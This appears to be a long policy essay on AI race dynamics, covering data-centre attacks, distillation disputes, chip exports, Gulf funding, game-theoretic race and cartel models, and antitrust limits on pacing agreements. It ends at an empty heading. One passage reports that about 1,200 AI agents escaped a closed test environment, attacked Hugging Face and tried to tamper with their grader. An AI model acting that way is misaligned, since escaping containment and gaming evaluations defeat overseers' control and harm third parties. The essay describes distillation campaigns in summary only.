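The Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site in March because Amazon hosted American military work there. Amazon declined to comment. A US Air Force contractor told reporters that classified work stays in facilities reserved for the United States, but that the attacks might have affected contractors' data. The stated target was military, but the services that failed were ordinary cloud storage, databases and rented servers. The attacks were part of a wider war, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Iran was trying to stop anyone from training a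 frontier model.

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres support the claim that such sites are hard to defend. Amazon's fences, guards and cameras are meant to keep out intruders, not drones, and its backup system could not cope with the loss of two zones at once. The attacks are much weaker evidence about whether mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would work. Iran was already fighting the United States, had no frontier AI project to lose, and hit an American company's property in other countries. An attack on a data centre on American or Chinese soil would be a far more serious step.

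### Who could carry out the threat

The United States and China both have large intelligence services, military hackers and long-range missiles, so either could take every step on the escalation ladder. China's models are only months behind, and the case for preventive war is weak as long as Beijing thinks it can catch up, even though having far less compute could give it more reason to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) see this narrow gap as a reason to doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive AI self-improvement could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

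Russia has the spies, hackers and missiles to threaten American or Chinese AI projects, but it has little frontier AI of its own for them to sabotage in return. The United States and China would have to deter it with other threats, including nuclear ones. Britain, France and Israel could probably manage some covert sabotage, but openly attacking an American or Chinese data centre would be enormously risky for them. The Netherlands and Taiwan could withhold chipmaking machines or chips, which would slow future projects without stopping the data centres already running.

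Most excluded states, such as Brazil or Kenya, can do none of this. If a great power were close to dominating the world through AI, they would have to hope that another great power stopped it.

Countries that host foreign companies' computing could also become targets. A government that wanted to slow a rival without attacking its territory might attack a data centre that the rival's companies use abroad. American companies have data centres in the Gulf, and Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia. The host countries have no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and their own banks and hospitals may depend on the same data centres.

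## Whether outside pressure unites or divides the insiders

The coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin covers only the members of the group, but outsiders can change how those members treat one another. Members who distrust each other may still cooperate against a common threat. But a member who is losing ground may look outside for money, customers or political support. A member may also sell outsiders what the others want to withhold. AI companies and their governments have done all of these things since 2025.

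### A common complaint about Chinese developers

American developers compete fiercely, but several of them share the complaint that Chinese companies distill their models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleged that three Chinese developers had conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000, or under 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

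Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. They sent huge numbers of similar prompts about a few skills, such as coding, and sometimes asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer. Their own models could then learn from the results. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

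Any one of these requests can look harmless, but the pattern across many accounts reveals a campaign. Each developer sees only the requests sent to its own service, so competitors gain by comparing records. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were doing this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Only OpenAI confirmed it. US officials reportedly estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost profit.

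This kind of cooperation requires little sacrifice from the companies. A list of suspicious accounts doesn't help a competitor build a better model, and cybersecurity companies have long exchanged such information. Each developer still has to defend itself, and better defences at one company can shift the problem to another. Chinese developers rushed to distil Google's Gemini models after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

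The US government has taken the developers' side. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies advise American companies to share what they find and to alter their models' answers slightly when they suspect distillation.

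OpenAI followed on September 30 by accusing Moonshot. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that on July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send up to 16,000 requests that used one technique for exposing a model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI could link only a core of the activity to people connected with Moonshot, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026).

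### How much does distillation explain?

The security agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. The warning also gets some details wrong. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025.

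The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out on July 16. Because of the June order, Fable 5 had been available for only about eighteen days by then. That might be enough time to improve a model late in its training, but hardly to build one with 2.8 trillion parameters. The campaign OpenAI described peaked a week after Kimi K3's release, so most of it can't have contributed to the model. The blogger thezvi concludes in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation, but nowhere near all of it.

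Anthropic uses distillation to defend export controls. It argues that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, when much of that progress comes from distilling American models. It adds that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that the results depend partly on how much compute the copier has. But if a company can make up for missing chips by distilling, the controls achieve less than their supporters hoped. Anthropic's argument also makes the controls hard to judge, because slow Chinese progress would count as evidence that they work, while fast progress could be attributed to theft.

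China's Commerce Ministry replied in July that the accusations lacked evidence, that distillation was widespread and that American companies distil Chinese models too, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. In September the ministry accused Washington of trying to keep AI resources as the "exclusive preserve of a handful of companies", according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. It offered talks and threatened countermeasures, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports.

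The charge of a double standard is partly fair. The American developer Thinking Machines used one of Moonshot's earlier Kimi models to generate some of the training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude's answers. A better example for the ministry is Elon Musk's admission in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. American developers evidently distil one another's models, but they have campaigned together only against Chinese developers.

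On October 19 Washington sanctioned five Chinese entities over alleged theft of trade secrets. The Chinese ministry responded by defending the country's AI companies, according to Global Times' *China urges US to lift sanctions on five Chinese firms*, so the sanctions appear to be part of the same dispute.

American companies that sell chips or cloud services have much less reason to join it. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot in July of large-scale distillation and of getting banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Thailand. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions could follow within weeks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded by calling Chinese open models "excellent" and urging the government to let Americans use them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.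 Even OpenAI's president wouldn't confirm the distillation charge at that point.

Customers also gain from the models that the closed developers complain about. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, while Anthropic charges $50 for Fable. Chinese distillation therefore unites the companies that depend on selling closed models, but Nvidia and many American software companies benefit from it.

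### The quarrel over selling chips to China

Nvidia is a supplier rather than an insider, and it disagrees with some of its largest customers about whether it should sell chips to China.

Huang called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years. He argues that the controls give Huawei the market, and that Huawei can use the income to develop better chips. Selling to Chinese developers would also keep them tied to Nvidia's CUDA software. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the same argument in July, when he said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

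Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China gives away the main American advantage, because chips are what Chinese developers lack most. At Davos in January 2026, he compared the sales to giving North Korea nuclear weapons. Chinese companies owned only about a million H100e at the end of 2025, and the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so a million H200s would roughly double their compute. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered over two million.

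American chip buyers have a more selfish reason to object, since selling chips to China when supplies are short leaves fewer for them. In autumn 2025 Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon did too. Nvidia lobbied against it. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, but it was not in the final act.

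| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits |
| July 2025 | Said it would grant licences for the H20 after all |
| August 2025 | Agreed with Nvidia and AMD that the government would get 15% of their revenue from these sales |
| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, more than six times as fast as the H20, with 25% going to the government |
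| January 2026 | Published the conditions for H200 sales |
| November 2026 | Restricted the chips that Chinese companies can use in foreign data centres |

Huang met President Trump shortly before the July 2025 reversal, and his lobbying probably helped. But China was also withholding rare-earth magnets at the time, and Lutnick said the H20 was part of the deal to get them. China, an excluded country, thus used its own chokepoint to help one side of an argument among Americans.

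The revenue payments also gave the US government a financial interest in sales that many of its security officials and members of Congress thought dangerous. In January 2026 a large bipartisan majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted for a bill that would let Congress block chip exports much as it can block arms sales.

Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20 and later the H200, so the offer of American chips didn't stop China from building a domestic industry. That has weakened the best argument for selling, though Huang can fairly reply that Washington had already given Beijing reason not to depend on Nvidia. Beijing's reluctance also meant that these sales didn't supply China with as many chips as Amodei had feared.

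Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that included the restricted Blackwell generation, according to The Information. If the chips came through Thai intermediaries, as Kratsios alleged, Moonshot could have obtained them without any American company breaking with the others. Restricted chips can leak if just one buyer in the supply chain cares more about money than about US export rules.

Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world in 2025, so its conduct doesn't fit the idea of a losing insider who turns to outsiders for help. Its interests differ from Anthropic's because it makes money from every additional buyer of chips, while Anthropic competes with what those buyers build. Nvidia has still invested in Anthropic despite their disagreement.

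### Competing for Gulf money

The search for Gulf capital is a better example of insiders turning outward because they fear falling behind. In 2024 Anthropic refused to let Saudi investors buy its shares, citing national security. In July 2025 Amodei told employees, in a message that Wired published, that the company would seek money from the Gulf after all. He wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He still opposed building large training clusters there, and wanted investors who would have no say in the company. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September.

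In May 2025 OpenAI agreed with the Emirati company G42 to build a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, together with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. According to the Wall Street Journal, Musk tried to get xAI included and warned G42 that Trump wouldn't approve the plan unless it was. The plan went ahead without xAI. In November xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

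This rivalry gives the Gulf states choices that most excluded countries lack. The Emirati fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, so it gains whichever of them does best. A company that refuses Gulf money on principle now leaves that money to its competitors, and Amodei gave roughly this reason for changing course.

The US government, however, decides how far the competition can go. G42 agreed to remove Huawei's equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, a small amount of compute compared with what OpenAI uses. The companies compete for Gulf partners, but the US government can use all of their deals to keep the region away from Chinese suppliers.

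### The nuclear club

The history of nuclear weapons provides a longer record of how insiders behave under outside pressure. Britain and the United States worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War under a secret 1943 agreement. Most members of Congress didn't know about the agreement, and in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952.

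The shared Soviet threat did not at first bring Britain and the United States back together. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and British and American officials were discussing closer cooperation when Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs in February 1950. Fuchs was a physicist who had worked on the bomb in both countries and had been spying for Moscow. The United States still had reason to want British help against the Soviet Union, but it now also had reason to fear that British secrets would leak.

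The United States and Britain resumed nuclear cooperation in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb a month later. The two events were so close together that it is hard to say which mattered more. But British success was probably essential, because the new American law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own, as Britain had.

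The two superpowers also cooperated to keep the nuclear club small. China's first test, in 1964, worried both, and Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb. In 1968 they both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this in 2015 as collusion between enemies. But France and China, which were already insiders in 1968, didn't join until 1992.

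Some insiders also helped outsiders with their nuclear programmes. The Soviet Union helped China in the late 1950s, France helped Israel in the same period, and China later helped Pakistan. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig finds that countries gave such help mainly when the recipient threatened a common enemy but not them, and he finds little sign that they did it for money.

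The quarrel over Nvidia's exports is different because its main cause is money. AI companies have to sell their products to pay for the next ones, whereas governments owned the bombs and never sold them. Selling AI also makes it harder to withhold than the bombs were, because a developer can learn something about a model from every answer it buys.

Catching up is also harder in AI because models become obsolete faster than early atomic bombs did. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, six years after the McMahon Act, and a bomb of the 1945 type was still worth having. A country that took six years to match today's best AI model would have something of little use. Matching an insider in order to negotiate terms with it, as Britain did, is therefore a much less promising strategy for France or Japan.

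A treaty would also have to separate what everyone may use from what only insiders may have. This is harder for AI than for nuclear technology. Inspectors can check whether a civilian reactor is producing material for bombs, but the same AI model can translate a letter or find a flaw in a power company's software. China also has a reason to resist such a division, since publishing models wins its developers foreign users. Chips are the closest equivalent to the factories that make bomb material. Because they are large investments controlled by few actors, the United States and China might find it easier to agree on restricting chips than models. At present, however, the United States is restricting China's access to advanced chips.

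### What happens in simulated races

Role-playing games have let people act out such conflicts before governments face them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising, totaling almost 200 hours of play, which three of its authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players usually form four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two actions of any kind, such as signing a treaty or blockading Taiwan, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret. Dice decide some of the results, which the facilitator reveals after all the teams have committed. The research leads through four levels to "radically transformative AI", which in the game has effects comparable to those of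 the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Outside rivalry usually united each country's players. The Chinese government and its company acted almost as one team, often without being told to. American companies also tended to side with their government, but they often wanted favourable rules or resources in return, and they deceived it much more than Chinese companies deceived theirs. Late in the game, the US government usually got them to work together through public-private partnerships, in which the companies often kept the final decision about using the most advanced AI.

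In quite a few games, the losing bloc attacked the leading one to stop it from finishing. Players agreed to slow down or develop AI together in only a few games, and defections were common. Teams playing companies talked a great deal about safety, but none delayed using its most advanced system because of safety concerns, even though facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

These patterns show how people play this game, and several features of its design encourage them. The rules give each team conditions for winning, and players suffer no real harm if they lose a war. The three facilitators, who decided how the players' freely chosen actions turned out, had also helped design the game and later wrote the study. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players came from groups interested in AI risk, and at least 39 games included some players with expert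 knowledge. This makes their moves better informed, but such players may also be quicker than most politicians to believe that transformative AI is close.

The game also shows little about how outsiders divide insiders. In early versions the designers tried adding teams without advanced AI research, but these had few options and rarely affected the outcome. The standard teams are the United States, China and AI developers such as Google and Tencent. No team represents a company whose main business is selling chips, or a Gulf investor, though these were the actors behind the two most expensive disputes of 2025.

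## Why the leaders race and whether they can agree to slow down

Teams playing companies in the simulated races never held back their best system for safety's sake. Outside the simulations, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX all endorsed slowing down in some form in September 2026, but their companies kept building. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to competitors who may be less careful, so it can keep building as fast as possible even if it sincerely wants the race to slow down.

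### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of working and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

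A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team must choose safety below *s* − 0.2 to win, so its expected payoff from winning is at best a little less than *s* − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − enmity). It therefore lets the leader win as long as *s* × enmity is no more than 0.2. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

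With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.2 if enmity is 1. The risk of disaster rises from 60% to 80% although nobody's technology has changed.

Both teams could do better by agreeing to take full precautions. The table gives their expected payoffs at an enmity of 0.5.

| What happens | Leader | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| They race | 0.4 | 0.2 |
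| Both take full precautions | 1 | 0.5 |
| The second team secretly cuts its safety to just under 0.8 and wins | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The second team gains from the agreement but would gain even more by breaking it. At an enmity of 1, however, a rival's safe victory is worth 0 to the team, so it gains nothing from the agreement and has no reason to sign.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before anyone knows who is ahead. They draw each team's capability at random from a range that starts at 0. A wider range makes capability matter more, because a team can gain at most 1 point by dropping its precautions. The next table applies their formulas to a range of 0 to 2, with enmity at 1.

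| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams nearly always make the race more dangerous. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. If capability ranges from 0 to 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

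More surprisingly, the race is safest when no competitor knows how capable anyone is, itself included. It is usually most dangerous when everyone's capabilities are known, because a leader who can see a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. If enmity is low and skill matters little, however, full information can be safer than each competitor knowing only its own capability. The default result complicates any agreement to slow down, since companies are unlikely to trust an agreement whose effects they can't observe. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust. An inspector could in principle confirm that a company was taking precautions without revealing how good its models were, though the same records often show both.

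The model describes a single contest with a single prize. But AI companies have released many generations of AI systems, and being a few months behind has not put any of the leaders out of business. Customers also pay for reliability, so precautions don't always reduce a company's sales. The model fits best if the first sufficiently advanced AI gives its owner a lasting advantage.

### When self-interest favours a pause

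*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for states. In its model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause and take full precautions. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that humans lose control of its AI, which hurts both states equally. If humans keep control, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and, in the harshest version of the model, the loser gets 0.

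If two equally capable states are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in a catastrophic loss of control. Racing is therefore the better choice only if the harm from losing control is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the other state is racing, pausing cuts the chance of winning to 18%, so the harm has to be much greater before a pause makes sense.

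| Cost of losing control (a safe win is worth 1) | Stable outcome for equal states |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

The middle row is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. The earlier result is reversed by an assumption about how bad a disaster would be. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, so a team that is about to lose may as well gamble. Roussel and colleagues let a disaster be far worse than a rival's victory, with a harm that exceeds the benefit of a safe win. If they set that harm at zero, their two equal states would race too.

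A state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. If one state would win 88% of the time when both behave alike, the paper's formulas imply that this leader should pause, whatever its rival does, once the harm from losing control reaches about 1.4. The weaker state should keep racing against a paused leader until the harm reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while its rival tries to overtake it, which would be a serious problem for a country as far ahead in compute as the United States.

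The exact thresholds are unreliable. They fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2 if the states are twice as uncertain about the technology. The model also assumes that a pause removes the whole risk, which likely overstates what a pause would achieve. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In practice, the decision depends on how bad leaders believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived cost is rising, citing opinion polls, expert statements and the AI safety summits that began in 2023. But one of their main examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, lasted only until January 2025. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the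 Hardest Test*. His reply suggests that he puts the cost well below 1.6.

### A slowdown as a cartel

Companies that agree to slow down have the same problem as companies that agree to keep prices high. Each gains from the agreement but would gain more by cheating while the others comply. Economists have a standard condition for when such a cartel can last without a court to enforce it.

Suppose *n* equal firms in a cartel share a profit of 1 each period, so each earns 1/*n*. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit once, after which the cartel collapses and profits fall to zero. Let *d* be the weight a firm places on the next period, so that at *d* = 0.9 a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. Staying honest forever is then worth 1/*n* divided by (1 − *d*), and cheating is worth 1. A firm does at least as well by staying honest if *d* is at least 1 − 1/*n*.

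If the others need *k* periods to detect the cheating, the cheater takes the whole profit *k* times, so the condition becomes *dᵏ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

| Firms | Minimum weight if the others notice after 1 period | After 3 periods | After 6 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The economist George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) made the detection of secret price cuts central to the theory of cartels. Customers who are offered a secret price cut may tell others about it, but an AI company can train a stronger model and use it internally for months, so its competitors may be slow to notice.

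The condition also assumes that the other firms can punish a cheater by competing normally afterwards. If one round of cheating wins permanently, they cannot. The cheater then keeps the whole profit in every later period, instead of the 1/*n* share it would get if every firm kept to the agreement, so cheating is better however patient the firms are.

A modest chance of a permanent win can be enough to break the agreement. If cheating wins for good with probability *q* and otherwise leads to the usual collapse, *d* must be at least (1 − 1/*n*) ÷ (1 − *q*). For five firms, a 10% chance raises the minimum from 0.80 to 0.89. At 20% it reaches 1, and no amount of patience is enough. An agreement is therefore easiest to keep while a lead of a few months brings only a few months' extra revenue. It is hardest to keep when a lead could become permanent, which is also when people most want an agreement.

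Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's review of the research, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), found that cartels lasted about five years on average. It concluded that new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger threats than cheating. If American AI developers agreed to slow down, the new competitors would be Chinese companies.

### From a staff letter to a draft law

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher number the next day. Amodei signed, and Altman said OpenAI had helped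 with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In an open letter quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, frontier lab employees wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The Decoder observes that the signatories agree on little else, which may explain how so many people could sign.

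The subject had become more urgent a week earlier, when OpenAI disclosed that about 1,200 of its AI agents had escaped from a closed environment during a hacking test. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

Amodei cited the attack on September 12 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months. He also argued that AI was now speeding up the development of its own successors. He proposed three steps:

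1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman agreed that companies should pace development and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

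On September 29 six executives signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" with Trump: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord has no legal force and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Their companies own much of the compute that the signatories use.

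Amodei went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a possible law. Developers would have to assess risks before training a powerful model or using it internally, submit to independent tests and let evaluators in. The government could block a model it considered unsafe. For 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a new model to help build its successor, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. Amodei still opposes a full pause, because he thinks authoritarian states might then build the most advanced AI first.

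Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its new frontier models to work on future ones, except for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It also postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares rose about 8% on the day of the announcement, The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports. Investors therefore did not seem to mind the delay, though many other things could have affected the price that day. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

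Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6–12 months. If each 60- to 90-day wait set American companies back by its full length, and Chinese companies never waited, two to six waits would use up that lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because developers could keep working with older models during each wait.

Outside evaluators would help because they could detect cheating sooner, which lowers *k* in the cartel condition. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that detection is enough. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors inside banks, but banks listen to those supervisors because a government can punish them. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the companies have not given evaluators quite the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A law with penalties would answer Karpf's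 objection better than a voluntary promise.

Others think the plan is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, replied to the September essay the next day by telling Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they didn't need anyone's permission. If they first demanded an antitrust exemption and a new approval system, he argued, the public would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He repeated this charge after the November essay. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) prints his first post at length.

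Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. It is reasonable to suspect it here, because audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and the evaluators have some ties to the companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR, which Amodei suggested as an evaluator, has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

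Sacks and others would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) criticizes the September essay for not mentioning it. In November, Amodei wrote that a new law should leave liability intact and let states pass stricter rules. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would have asked for the opposite. Officials could still write the rules under that law in a way that suits the largest companies. Liability is also a limited deterrent, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

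Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily is easier to follow if only two companies are at the frontier. The minimum weight in the cartel condition is 0.50 for two firms. If Google is a third, the minimum rises to 0.67, and a company that slows down alone has no assurance that anyone will join it. If the two agreed not to build superintelligence, as Sacks suggested, they could be breaking the law.

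### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could count as one, because competitors would be agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, mainly from triple damages, but it covers only part of what the companies are considering.

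Older antitrust cases suggest that good intentions may not be a defence. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. The carmakers were accused of slowing down a safety technology, whereas AI companies would be slowing a dangerous one. An engineers' society made an argument much closer to the AI companies' when it forbade its members to bid against one another on price, saying that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

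*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging," and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two former enforcers from the Biden administration, also see no need for an exemption. Kanter says the law doesn't forbid legitimate cooperation on safety, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports.

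He is probably right about much of what companies do together. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem, and sharing records of AI misbehaviour or suspicious accounts is similar. But that statement doesn't cover agreements about how fast to develop products or when to release them. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of contributors about such agreements in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which suggests that the question is unsettled.

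The agencies have also left companies with little guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in early 2026, but had not issued replacements when aicentral described the gap in *The "Safety" Cartel*. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any developer with a concern, and a company can ask the department to review a specific plan in advance.

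Antitrust law makes the cartel problem worse, since no court will enforce an illegal agreement and the companies would have to trust one another to keep it. A statute avoids both difficulties because competitors who obey the same law are not conspiring, and officials can fine a company that cheats, so the others don't have to punish it by resuming the race. Amodei therefore prefers regulation that also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. But an American statute can't slow down Chinese developers.

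### Agreements between governments

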